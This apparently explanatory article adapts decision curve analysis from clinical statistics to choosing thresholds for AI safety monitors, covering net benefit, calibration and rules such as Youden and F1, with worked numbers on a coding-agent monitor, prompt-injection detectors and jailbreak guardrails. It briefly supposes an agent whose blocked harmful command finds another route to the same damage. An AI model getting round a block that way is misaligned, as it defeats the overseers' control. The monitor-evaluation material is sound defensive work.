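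Choosing the threshold for accuracy alone would give a much lower net benefit. A common way to do this is to maximize the Youden index, which is the TPR minus the FPR. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that this measure also goes back to Peirce, who called it the "science of the method". In this example, it would put the threshold halfway between the two averages, with a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 12%. The monitor would then raise more than 12,000 false flags, and its net benefit would be about −524. Maximizing the Youden index gives the same threshold as maximizing net benefit only when the threshold probability equals the base rate, and here the threshold probability is almost 50 times the base rate.

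### Two ways to read the result

The break-even row has a precision of 4.8%, because precision at break-even always equals the threshold probability. Net benefit is positive when there are more than *w* true flags for every false one, which happens exactly when precision exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). So a developer who knows the precision on real traffic can tell whether the flags do more good than harm without knowing the base rate or the TPR. At an exchange rate of 1/20, the hijack detector's precision of 7.6% would be high enough, but the 0.4% estimated for rarer attacks would not.

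Precision can't show which threshold is best, though. In the table, it rises as the threshold gets stricter, reaching 45% in the last row, but by then net benefit has fallen from 19 to 8 because the monitor misses so much.

Net benefit also looks small when harm is rare, because it can't exceed the base rate. In the example, the best setting gives 0.00019 per output, and a perfect monitor would reach only 0.001. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) suggests dividing net benefit by the base rate, so that a perfect model always scores 100%. In the paper's example, 10% of patients have the disease and a model has a net benefit of 0.055, or 55% of the maximum. That is as good as treating 55% of the sick patients and nobody else. The monitor at its best threshold reaches 19%. This percentage makes the room for improvement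 easier to see, but it doesn't measure the total good done, which also depends on how much harmful traffic there is.

### The cost of screening every case

So far, screening has been free. In practice, each check uses computing power and may delay the output, whether or not the monitor flags it. If *c* is the cost of screening one case divided by the benefit of one true flag, the formula becomes

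net benefit = TPR × *b* − *w* × FPR × (1 − *b*) − *c*

Suppose the delay and computation for each output are together equivalent to losing 3.6 seconds of the user's work. Over 100,000 outputs, that adds up to 100 hours, which equals the value of 2.5 true flags at 40 hours each. The net benefit at the best threshold falls from about 19 to 16.6. If the loss were more than about 27 seconds per output, the monitor wouldn't be worth running at any threshold.

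When the harm of a test is hard to express in the same unit as its benefit, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests someone would do to find one case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one dangerous prostate cancer puts the harm of a scan at 1/30 of the benefit, or 0.033. The analyst subtracts this harm from the model's net benefit at every threshold. The coding example implies that the developer would screen up to 40,000 outputs to catch one harmful command.

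A screening burden that is modest in a clinic can rule out screening when harm is rare. A burden of 0.033 per case screened would still leave some net benefit where a quarter of the men have a dangerous tumour. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would be 33 times the net benefit of a perfect monitor. If a developer wouldn't screen 1,000 outputs to find one harmful one, even a perfect monitor isn't worth running on this traffic.

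Screening takes the same amount of work at every threshold, so it doesn't change which threshold is best. It does affect which monitor to choose and whether to run one at all, since flagging nothing requires no screening. If one monitor gains two more true flags per 100,000 outputs than another, net of false ones, it justifies at most 80 extra hours of work, or about three seconds per output. Developers can reduce the work by sending only part of the traffic through a slow check, as OpenAI does.

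When nobody can quantify the burden of running a model, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* allows an informal judgment, such as whether it's worth calculating the model for 100 patients to avoid 39 biopsies. For the monitor, the developer would ask whether it's worth running about 5,200 checks to gain the equivalent of one true flag with no false ones.

### What the formula takes for granted

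The formula weighs harm against benefit at the same rate for all cases. Kerr and colleagues state the assumption that every patient with the disease has the same expected benefit from the intervention, every patient without the disease has the same expected harm, and neither depends on the predicted risk. The formula still works if harms vary between individual cases, as long as the flagged cases are typical of the rest.

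False flags often won't be spread evenly across harmless commands. In the coding example, a false flag might waste 11 hours for the 10% of harmless commands that come from unattended overnight runs and one hour for the other 90%, which still averages two hours. At an FPR of 0.1%, the 100 false flags waste 200 hours if they fall evenly. But overnight runs may need more unusual commands and so draw more false flags. If 90 of the 100 false flags fell on overnight runs, the total waste would be 1,000 hours, equivalent to the benefit of 25 true flags, and the net benefit would drop from +17 to about −3 with the same TPR and FPR.

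One remedy is to calculate net benefit separately for groups in which the harms and benefits of intervention differ. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with two invented models and a population made up of two groups, one with a threshold probability of 40% and the other with 60%. Over the whole population, the models look almost equal, with net benefits of 0.202 and 0.196 at the 40% threshold and 0.140 and 0.134 at the 60% threshold. Within the groups, the first model is better in the 40% group, where the second model's net benefit is only 0.143, and the second is better in the 60% group, with 0.191 compared with 0.140 for the first. For an AI developer, the groups might be agents running overnight and people working at a keyboard.

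The formula also treats the third false flag in a session as no more harmful than the first. In Claude Code's auto mode, it can be much more harmful, because a third denial in a row ends an unattended run. Suppose a single denial wastes a minute and an ended overnight run wastes six hours. Ninety-nine false flags in 99 different sessions would waste 99 minutes, but the same number in 33 unattended sessions, three in a row in each, would waste about 198 hours. The formula can also overcount benefits. If ten flagged requests belong to one attack and blocking any one of them would have stopped it, the ten true flags prevent only one attack.

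Developers can avoid much of this problem by counting each whole session or attack, instead of each single output, as a case. They then have to measure the base rate, TPR and FPR per session too, and count an attack as caught if the monitor stops it in time.

The calculation also gives every true flag the same benefit, so a monitor gets equal credit for stopping a clumsy attack and a devastating one. If clumsy attacks are easier to detect, the flagged harmful outputs will be less serious than average. At an FPR of 0.1%, the monitor in the example catches 22 harmful outputs and wastes 200 hours on false flags. It needs to save about nine hours per true flag to break even, which it easily does if each one saves 40. If it mostly caught commands whose damage takes an hour or two to repair, it would waste more time than it saved. Some true flags bring no benefit, for instance when the attacker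 tries again and succeeds.

Finally, the formula allows only one intervention, which each case either receives or doesn't. A developer might prefer to send slightly suspicious requests to a weaker model and block only the worst. *The continuous net benefit* (2026) extends the measure to decisions that vary along a continuum. If there are only a few separate interventions, the developer can also add a column for each one to the table of outcomes and choose the one with the lowest expected loss for each case.

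## How is a decision curve drawn and read?

Net benefit depends on the exchange rate, which developers rarely know exactly. In the coding example, a true flag saves 40 hours and a false one wastes two, so the exchange rate is 1/20. But the time a false flag wastes depends on how long the blocked agent waits for someone to come back to it, and the true average could be from 24 minutes to eight hours. The exchange rate would then be between 1/100 and 1/5. A decision curve plots the monitor's net benefit over that range, which shows the developer whether the uncertainty matters.

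### Drawing the curve

1. Decide what a flag will trigger, and choose the range of threshold probabilities that could be reasonable for that intervention.
2. At each threshold probability, flag every case that scores at or above it, and count the true and false flags.
3. Calculate net benefit with the matching exchange rate, which for a threshold probability *t* is *t*/(1 − *t*).
4. Plot the results against threshold probability, beside the net benefit of flagging nothing and of flagging everything.

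The second step only works if the scores are probabilities, so a developer with raw scores has to convert them first. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* did this by fitting an S-shaped curve that brought the model's outputs closer to the observed frequency of bleeding.

Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everything has a TPR and an FPR of 100%, so its net benefit is

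*b* − *w* × (1 − *b*)

where *b* is the base rate. This is positive when the threshold probability is below the base rate and negative when it is above. Both defaults are real options. A developer with no monitor flags nothing, and Anthropic came close to flagging everything on one subject when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

The table gives the results for the coding example, in which 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, assuming the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities. Net benefit is per 100,000 outputs.

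| Exchange rate | Threshold probability | True flags | False flags | Net benefit of the monitor | Net benefit of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.01% | 98 | 43,092 | 94 | 90 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 88 | 12,237 | 76 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1% | 57 | 1,566 | 41 | −899 |
| 1/20 | 4.8% | 30 | 222 | 19 | −4,895 |
| 1/5 | 17% | 13 | 29 | 7.5 | −19,880 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | −99,800 |

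The monitor's threshold changes from row to row, getting stricter as each false flag counts for more. A monitor that outputs only yes or no can't adjust its threshold, but it still has a decision curve. Suppose it catches 50 of the harmful outputs and raises 999 false flags at every exchange rate. Its net benefit is 40 at an exchange rate of 1/100, almost as good as the adjustable monitor's, but it falls to zero at 1/20 and to −150 at 1/5.

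### Reading the curve

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* suggests thinking of the vertical axis as benefit and the horizontal axis as preference. A doctor at the left end worries mostly about missing a cancer, and one at the right end mostly about an unnecessary biopsy. At each point on the horizontal axis, the best strategy is the one with the highest curve. If the same strategy is highest across the whole plausible range, nobody needs to settle on an exact exchange rate. The coding monitor's curve is above both defaults from 1/100 to 1/5, so the developer should use the monitor if a false flag wastes anywhere from 24 minutes to eight hours, provided that the burden of screening is small enough.

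If the curves cross within the range, the guide's usual conclusion is that the benefit is unproven, or that the model is useful only in settings with certain preferences. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines a model's clinical utility as its net benefit minus that of the better default, and calls the model clinically harmful if this difference is negative at any threshold. By that definition, the yes-or-no monitor is harmful, although a developer with an exchange rate of 1/100 would gain from using it.

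The coding monitor's lead over the better default is largest at a threshold probability of 0.1%, which is the base rate. The two defaults are equally good there, so a monitor has the most to add. This lead doesn't justify operating at 0.1%, because that threshold is appropriate only if the benefit of one true flag equals the harm of 999 false ones.

When the existing practice is to flag everything, the gain may be easier to understand as the number of interventions avoided. To calculate this number, divide the monitor's lead over flagging everything by the exchange rate. At an exchange rate of 1/10,000, the coding monitor's lead of about four true flags is equivalent to about 41,000 fewer needless interventions with no additional misses.

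The same conversion helps when comparing two models. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) considers whether to add cholesterol to a model that uses age and sex to choose patients for cardiac catheterization. At a threshold of 30%, the model with cholesterol avoids about four procedures per 100 patients without missing more disease. At 15%, it avoids only about 0.3 per 100, so more than 300 patients would need a cholesterol measurement to spare one of them the procedure. Testing that many patients may be reasonable with a cheap blood test, but it wouldn't be with an MRI scan.

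At high thresholds, net benefit is hard to read because the monitor flags so few cases. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, suggests also plotting precision against threshold probability. The monitor breaks even when its precision equals the threshold probability, so it beats flagging nothing wherever its precision is above the plot's diagonal. At a threshold of 50%, the coding monitor's net benefit is only about two per 100,000 outputs, which might be too small to see on the decision curve, but its precision of about 66% is clearly above the diagonal. However, precision curves don't show which of two monitors has the higher net benefit unless both flag the same share of cases.

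Hoessly also shows that a monitor is better than the other default, flagging everything, when the share of harmful cases among those it doesn't flag is below the threshold probability. This condition is easy to meet when harm is rare. Only 0.1% of the coding outputs are harmful overall, far below a threshold of 4.8%.

### Axes for rare harms

If the axis ran from 0% to 100%, almost everything of interest in the coding example would be close to the left edge. On a graph 20 centimetres wide, the line for flagging everything would cross zero 0.2 millimetres from that edge, and the threshold for an exchange rate of 1/20 would be less than a centimetre from it. Half the width would cover thresholds above 50%, which imply that blocking a harmless command is worse than letting a harmful one through.

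One solution is to plot only the plausible range of thresholds. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* does this for a rare outcome, plotting net benefit per 1,000 patients at low risks only. It also marks the threshold chosen in advance, at which a false alarm counts about one eleventh as much as a true one. If the plausible range covers several powers of ten, a logarithmic axis is better because it gives 0.1% to 1% the same width as 1% to 10%.

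The vertical axis needs adjusting too. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) recommends cutting it off slightly below zero, typically at −0.01, because readers need to know where net benefit becomes negative but not how far it falls. In the coding example, −0.01 would be −1,000 per 100,000 outputs. The monitor's curve never rises above 100, so it would look almost flat on that scale. A cutoff of about −10 per 100,000 would work better.

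### Why a calibrated score can't do worse than the defaults

Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated, so that a share *r* of the outputs it scores at *r* are harmful. Flagging one of these outputs brings an average net benefit of

*r* − (1 − *r*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*r* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

where *t* is the threshold probability. This is positive if the score is above *t*, zero if it equals *t*, and negative if it is below. A monitor that flags everything at or above *t* therefore gets all the gains and none of the losses. Flagging everything gets the same gains but adds the losses from outputs below *t*, while flagging nothing gets neither. So the monitor can't do worse than either default.

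For example, suppose a calibrated monitor scores 1,000 outputs at each of three levels, and the exchange rate is 1/20.

| Score | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | Net benefit of flagging them, in true flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 990 | −39.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 950 | +2.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 800 | +160 |

Flagging all 3,000 outputs has a net benefit of 123. Flagging only those that score at least 4.8%, which leaves out the first row, raises the net benefit to 162.5.

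Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) prove this result in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* for moderate calibration, which means that the predicted risk matches the event rate at each level of risk. A correct average prediction isn't enough. They also describe a stricter standard, in which predictions are right for every combination of patient characteristics, but they consider it unrealistic and show that decision-makers don't need it to avoid net harm.

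The guarantee holds in expectation, so a calibrated monitor can fall below a default in a particular sample by chance. Hoessly points out that it also holds only for the traffic as a whole. Suppose a monitor gives 2,000 outputs a score of 5%. Half come from a group in which 1% are harmful, and half from a group in which 9% are. The score is calibrated overall, and flagging all 2,000 has a net benefit of 5 at an exchange rate of 1/20. But the net benefit is −39.5 in the first group and +44.5 in the second, so people in the first group would be better off without the monitor.

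Calibration doesn't guarantee a gain either. A monitor that gave every output a score of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated in the coding example, but it would only match the better default.

A monitor can also avoid net harm without being calibrated everywhere. According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, recalibration can't improve net benefit at a given threshold if the monitor is already calibrated at that threshold and higher scores always mean higher risk. For example, if the threshold is 4.8% and the monitor scores some outputs at 60% when only 20% of them are harmful, the error doesn't matter because the monitor should flag them either way.

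### What causes net harm

If a monitor does worse than a default for reasons other than chance, at least one assumption behind this result must be wrong.

A developer may choose a threshold that doesn't match the exchange rate. In the coding example, a threshold that allows a false positive rate of 5% gives a net benefit of −175, while the matching threshold would give +19 with the same scores.

The probabilities may be wrong. If the coding monitor overstated the odds of harm tenfold, outputs with a 0.5% chance of being harmful would score about 4.8%. At a threshold of 4.8%, it would then raise about 68 true flags and 3,180 false ones, for a net benefit of −91. If it understated the odds tenfold instead, its net benefit would fall sharply, to about 6, but that is still better than flagging nothing.

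Van Calster and Vickers found the same asymmetry in the simulations in *Calibration of risk prediction models*. They started with accurate probabilities for 500,000 cases in each setting and distorted them without changing their order, so AUROC stayed the same. Overestimating risk sometimes made a model worse than treating nobody at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimating it sometimes made a model worse than treating everyone at thresholds below that rate. Predictions that were too extreme could cause both problems, while predictions that were too close to the average never did worse than treating everyone or treating nobody. Since thresholds for rare harms are usually well above the event rate, overestimation is the greater danger for AI monitors.

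Van Calster and Vickers also discuss the two prostate cancer models with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61, from the comparison cited in *Decision curve analysis*. About 41% of the men had cancer. The model with the higher AUROC underestimated risk, and at some risk thresholds below 41% it was worse than giving every man a biopsy. The other model overestimated risk, and at some thresholds above 41% it was worse than giving nobody a biopsy.

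In another case, they developed a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The model did worse than a default at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Correcting its probabilities removed the harm. But they seem to have used the same 315 patients to make and test the correction, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

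The intervention may not help. For example, an agent whose harmful command is blocked may find another way to do the same thing. The benefit of the coding monitor's 30 true flags has to outweigh the roughly 440 hours wasted by its 222 false ones. If fewer than about four in ten of the blocks on harmful commands prevented the damage, the monitor would do more harm than good.

Finally, the formula may leave out a burden, such as the resources used for screening. At an exchange rate of 1, the coding monitor's net benefit is less than two true flags per 100,000 outputs, so the monitor would not be worth running if screening those outputs took resources equivalent to 2.5 true flags.

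### Common misreadings

A decision curve nearly always slopes down, because the penalty for false flags rises with the threshold probability. Choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit therefore usually means choosing the lowest threshold on the graph. In the coding example, the highest net benefit in the table is 94, at a threshold of 0.01%. A developer who adopted that threshold would raise 43,092 false flags. If each false flag still did 1/20 as much harm as a true flag did good, the real net benefit would be about −2,056.

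On a decision curve, the exchange rate changes with the score cutoff, so the curve is highest where false flags are assumed to hardly matter. Looking for the cutoff with the highest net benefit makes sense when the exchange rate stays at 1/20.

A related mistake is to recommend a model because it does well at some thresholds, even if doctors wouldn't typically use them. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* gives the example of a cancer model that beats the defaults at thresholds of 25% to 50%. Doctors typically recommend a biopsy at a risk of around 10%, so using the model would do harm compared with giving everyone a biopsy. An investigator might still report that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities".

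Plotting too wide a range makes this easier. No reasonable decision-maker would demand an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so a model's performance at 80% is irrelevant. Investigators should choose the range based on the consequences of the intervention, before they see the results. The tonsillectomy study evaluated thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because these are above the typical bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. That seems a weak reason for the lower limit, because closer observation may be worthwhile at a risk of 2%, however common bleeding is.

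Some decision curves aren't tied to a stated decision. If a developer reports that a monitor has a positive net benefit at a 5% threshold but doesn't say what a flag triggers, readers can't tell whether that threshold is sensible. A monitor that triggers a retry at one score and an account suspension at another needs a separate range of thresholds for each action.

Small bumps in a curve may also be noise. In the catheterization example, adding cholesterol appears to bring a little benefit at a threshold of 15%, none at 20%, and more at 25%. The analysis attributes the dip to chance. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* recommends smoothing such curves, but acknowledges that some statisticians prefer to show the data as they are. It also warns against drawing the curve from the data used to build the model without correcting for overfitting, because the model will then look better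 than it is.

### Averaging over thresholds

When two curves cross, a single number would make it easier to choose between the models. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete, 2016) proposes the area under the curve over the range of interest. A single number is also convenient for training, and Chi and Birbil use this area to build a risk score.

The plain area gives equal weight to every threshold in the range. But *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that a clinician certainly prefers some thresholds to others and may have only one. For rare harms, equal weighting also gives too much weight to high thresholds. If the range is 0.1% to 20%, about 95% of the weight goes to thresholds above 1%.

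Talluri and Shete therefore weight each threshold by how common it is among decision-makers, which they estimate from past treatment decisions and predicted risks. In simulations where one model was truly better, the weighted area detected the smallest difference in 53% of trials, compared with 31% for testing the curves at individual thresholds. Pooling information across thresholds should improve detection somewhat, and this improvement doesn't show that the weighted area reflects the good a model does.

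*The continuous net benefit* identifies a problem with averaging net benefit across thresholds, even if the distribution of thresholds is right. Net benefit is measured in true flags, so the average assumes that a true flag is worth the same at every threshold. Suppose one monitor has a net benefit of 41 at an exchange rate of 1/100 and 7.5 at 1/5, while another has 40 and 10. The second has the higher average, 25 against about 24. But if a false flag is equally bad in both settings, a true flag is worth 100 false flags in the first setting and five in the second. Measured in false flags, the first monitor averages about 2,069 and the second 2,025, so the order reverses.

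The continuous net benefit addresses this by weighting each threshold by the stakes involved:

continuous net benefit = ∫ ω(*t*) × NB(*t*)/*t* d*t*

Here NB(*t*) is the net benefit at threshold *t*, and the weight ω(*t*) is large only when a true flag does a lot of good and a false flag does a lot of harm. Setting ω(*t*) to *t*(1 − *t*) ranks models in the same order as the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. That weight is largest at 50%, which is seldom the threshold for important decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests keeping the Brier score's approach but averaging only over the relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

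The main difficulty with the continuous net benefit is choosing the weights. Its developers asked a clinician about treatment for heart disease and chose weights that rose between risks of 5% and 10%. They used these to compare three models and a simpler policy. The best scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people and the worst 7.3. Equal weights gave slightly different values but the same ranking, as expected when one curve is above another throughout the range. The developers recommend the measure only as a supplement to the decision curve, and say it loses practical meaning if nobody can roughly estimate the weights.

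## How should the threshold be chosen?

A decision curve shows the range of exchange rates over which a monitor is worth using, but a running monitor needs one threshold. Developers choose it in several ways, mostly without explicitly weighing false alarms against missed harms, but every choice implies an exchange rate between the two. As long as higher scores mean higher risk, the threshold probability in use is the share of harmful cases among those scoring right at the threshold.

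The table applies six rules to the coding monitor, which screens 100,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. The actual harm of a false flag is 1/20 of the benefit of a true flag.

| Rule | True flags | False flags | Implied exchange rate | Net benefit at 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated exchange rate of 1/20 | 30 | 222 | 1/20 | +19 |
| FPR of at most 1% | 50 | 999 | 1/67 | 0 |
| Miss rate of at most 10% | 90 | 14,795 | 1/1,300 | −650 |
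| 500 flags for review | 39 | 461 | 1/35 | +16 |
| Highest Youden index | 88 | 12,227 | 1/999 | −524 |
| Highest F1 | 19 | 70 | 1/9 | +16 |

The first rule necessarily performs best because of how it is defined. The other rules imply exchange rates that differ by a factor of about 150 for the same monitor and traffic.

### Stating the cost ratio

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, use a stated ratio to screen the documents an AI system looks up before it answers, since an attacker may have planted false ones. They decide how many times worse it is to let a planted document through than to block a genuine one, and set the threshold at 1/(1 + that number), which equals *w*/(1 + *w*). None of the published defences they surveyed ties its threshold to harm in this way. Most use a fixed setting or a percentile of clean documents' scores. Of 21 published evaluations, 12 give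 no FPR at the threshold in use, so a reader can't work out the exchange rate the defence implies.

The formula needs accurate probabilities. Without them, a developer can search labelled cases for the cutoff that gives the lowest weighted total of errors. Van Calster and colleagues did this for the ADNEX tumour model, using the error weights implied by the usual 10% threshold. The best cutoff was 6%, because the model underestimated risk in the patients studied. Neither method helps much when scores cluster near 0 and 1, and Kumar and Sahaym found that a threshold based on error weights changed no decision in 12 of 26 test settings.

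### Caps and quotas

A cap on the FPR limits how many harmless users the monitor disturbs, and a developer can check it using only harmless examples. But the exchange rate it implies depends on how common harmful outputs are. In the coding example, a 1% cap implies an exchange rate of 1/67. If harmful outputs became ten times as common, the same cap would imply about 1/7, as if each false flag had become ten times as bad.

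Caps are more useful for comparing policies. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes, on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. One policy blocked every prompt that scored at least 0.5. The other blocked only the highest-scoring prompts and, for those with middling scores, checked the reply before releasing it. At their initial settings, the first policy allowed answers to 2.4% of harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of safe ones, while the second allowed answers to 5.6% and refused 4.0%, so it isn't obvious which is better. When both were retuned to refuse 4% of safe prompts, the first allowed answers to 4.6% of harmful prompts and the second to 3.9%. When both refused 10%, the first allowed answers to 2.4% and the second to 2.1%.

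The comparison doesn't show whether 4% or 10% is the right budget. If 1% of real requests were harmful, raising the simple policy's budget from 4% to 10% would stop about 22 more harmful requests per 100,000 and refuse 5,940 more harmless ones, or about 270 extra refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. A threshold can also exceed its budget on new data, for reasons covered in the next section. One tuned to refuse at most 10% of safe prompts refused 14% of the safe prompts that Cognetti and Krishnamachari had held back.

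Other developers cap the miss rate and then let through as many harmless requests as they can. This cap sets a minimum TPR, which Van Calster and colleagues object to even when it sounds reasonable, such as finding at least 90% of cancers. For the coding monitor, catching 90 of the 100 harmful outputs means raising almost 15,000 false flags.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, add a statistical guarantee to this rule. Their monitors are general-purpose language models that answer only "block" or "allow", so they vary the monitor's instructions instead of a threshold. Their simpler method works as follows:

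1. Generate 20 candidate sets of instructions.
2. Test each one on attacks set aside for the purpose, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its miss rate.
3. Discard every candidate whose bound exceeds the cap, which they set at 10%, 20% or 30%.
4. From the rest, choose the one that allows the most harmless inputs.

In four of twelve settings for detecting prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input), no candidate qualified. A second method, which rewrites the detector's instructions in response to its errors, found a qualifying candidate in all twelve. Jawad and colleagues also ran the second method on 50 random splits of one dataset with a 20% cap. It certified a candidate in 49 splits, and all 49 stayed within the cap on new examples. The guarantee doesn't cover a change in the mix of attacks or an attacker who keeps trying variations. Certifying a strict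 cap also takes many examples. Even for a single candidate, showing with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes at least 230 attacks with no misses.

Two monitors can meet the same cap on missed attacks but block very different shares of harmless inputs. On one benchmark with a 10% cap, the first method's instructions missed 6% of attacks and blocked 16% of harmless inputs, while the second method's missed 2% and blocked 42%. If 0.1% of traffic were attacks, the second method's instructions would block about 6,500 more harmless inputs for each extra attack they stopped.

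A quota, such as 500 reviews a day, fits the available staff, but it makes the threshold depend on traffic. If the coding monitor's traffic doubled and reviewers still read only 500 flags, the implied exchange rate would move from 1/35 to 1/20, though nobody's view of the costs had changed. A quota can also be too large. At the costs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight example, a case is worth reviewing only if it has at least a 9% chance of being positive. With the higher-AUROC model, 11% of the reviewed cases were positive at 5,000 reviews a month, but under 7% were at 20,000, and the team would then lose about $51,000 more than if it reviewed nothing.

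### The Youden index

The Youden index, TPR minus FPR, looks neutral because it contains neither costs nor a base rate. To see what it assumes, set the threshold probability equal to the base rate *b* in the net benefit formula, TPR × *b* − *w* × FPR × (1 − *b*). The exchange rate *w* is then *b*/(1 − *b*), so *w* × (1 − *b*) is simply *b*, and the formula becomes

net benefit = *b* × (TPR − FPR)

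Since the base rate *b* is the same at every cutoff, the cutoff with the highest Youden index also has the highest net benefit at this exchange rate. With a base rate of 0.1%, the exchange rate is 1/999, so each false flag barely reduces net benefit. That exchange rate would be right for the coding monitor if a false flag wasted about 2.4 minutes, but it wastes two hours.

*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives a general version of the index that replaces TPR − FPR with

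TPR + R × (1 − FPR), where R = *w* × (1 − *b*)/*b*

The ordinary index sets R to 1. The coding monitor needs an R of about 50, because harmless outputs are so common that a one-point increase in FPR cancels the benefit of a 50-point increase in TPR.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derives the same result and points out that it contradicts Youden, who wrote that his index assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives. That is true only when half the population has the disease. Smits imagines a test with three possible cutoffs, whose error rates are the same in two populations with disease prevalences of 25% and 75%. If both errors are equally bad, the best cutoff differs between the populations. The Youden index picks the same cutoff in both, which treats a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm in the first population and a third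 as bad in the second. Smits doubts that an oncologist would consider a missed lung cancer worse in one sex than in the other.

Smits does accept the index for screening when disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The nearest equivalent for an AI monitor is a flag that only starts a quick automated check. Using the index is much harder to defend on those grounds when a flag triggers a block or suspension.

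In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for three safety classifiers with the Youden index and call the result optimal. They also try a "pessimistic" threshold, the lowest score of any known harmful case in the test set. The test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, so the counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful records caught | Harmless records flagged |
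|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden, 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | Pessimistic, 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | Youden, 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Pessimistic, 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both, 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

With BERT, the pessimistic threshold catches 14 more harmful records and flags 53 more harmless ones, or about four extra harmless records for each extra harmful one. If 0.1% of real traffic were harmful, that ratio would be nearly 3,800 to one. The pessimistic threshold also depends on a single record, and adding more harmful records can only lower it. In a larger set of known harmful prompts, Kezins and colleagues found some that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below both thresholds for all three classifiers. A developer who lowered the threshold enough to catch those prompts would probably flag almost everything.

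### The best F1

F1 combines precision and recall, and it also has an exchange rate hidden in it. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × true flags / (all flags + all harmful cases)

Flagging one more case with probability *p* of being harmful adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. The threshold probability that maximizes F1 is therefore half the best F1 the monitor can reach.

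For the coding monitor, the best F1 is about 0.20, which makes the threshold probability 10% and the exchange rate about 1/9. That rate happens to be close enough to 1/20 to work fairly well, but it depends on how good the monitor is. If a better monitor reached an F1 of 0.9, the threshold probability would be 45%, and the developer would be treating a false flag as almost as bad as a missed deletion.

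The weight F1 gives to false flags relative to missed harmful outputs also depends on the share of test outputs that are harmful. If half were harmful, the coding monitor's best F1 would be 0.88, at a cutoff that flags 14% of harmless outputs. In real traffic, that cutoff would produce about 14,500 false flags and a net benefit of around −630.

*AlignTree* (2025), a filter for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, uses F-beta, a variant of F1 in which the developer chooses how heavily recall counts. The relative weight this implies for the two errors still depends on the monitor's quality and the base rate. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) trained models to detect opioid misuse on the assumption that a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm. With accurate probabilities, that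 ratio alone would put the threshold at 25%. They instead searched for the threshold with the best F1, which doesn't use the ratio.

The best threshold depends on what counts as an error. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.60 when they scored Jev's classification of prompts. The best threshold was 0.74 when they scored the final outcome, including the main model's own refusals, and averaged F1 over harmful and safe prompts.

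### When wrong probabilities score better

Van Calster and colleagues find that every classification measure they examined, including accuracy, the Youden index and F1, is improper (it can reward wrong probabilities) at the thresholds doctors would use, other than 50% or the base rate. Accuracy is proper only at 50%, because it counts false positives and false negatives equally, and the Youden index is proper only at the base rate.

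Suppose the coding monitor gives accurate probabilities and the developer fixes the threshold at 4.8%. The monitor's Youden index is then about 0.30. If the monitor overstated the odds of harm fiftyfold, the same threshold would flag many more outputs, and the index would rise to 0.76. A developer who compared the two versions by Youden index would choose the one with the wrong probabilities, and net benefit would fall from +19 to −524.

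Something similar happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities. All the strictly proper measures improved, but nearly all the summary measures of classification got markedly worse. Making the correction on the same 894 women used to measure its effect probably overstates the improvement, but a sound measure shouldn't have gotten worse at all.

### Asking people for the exchange rate

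The simplest way to find *w* is to ask how many harmless requests someone would block to stop one harmful one. If the answer is 20, *w* is 1/20, as in the coding example. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer. The model did better than both defaults over that whole range, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on a single threshold.

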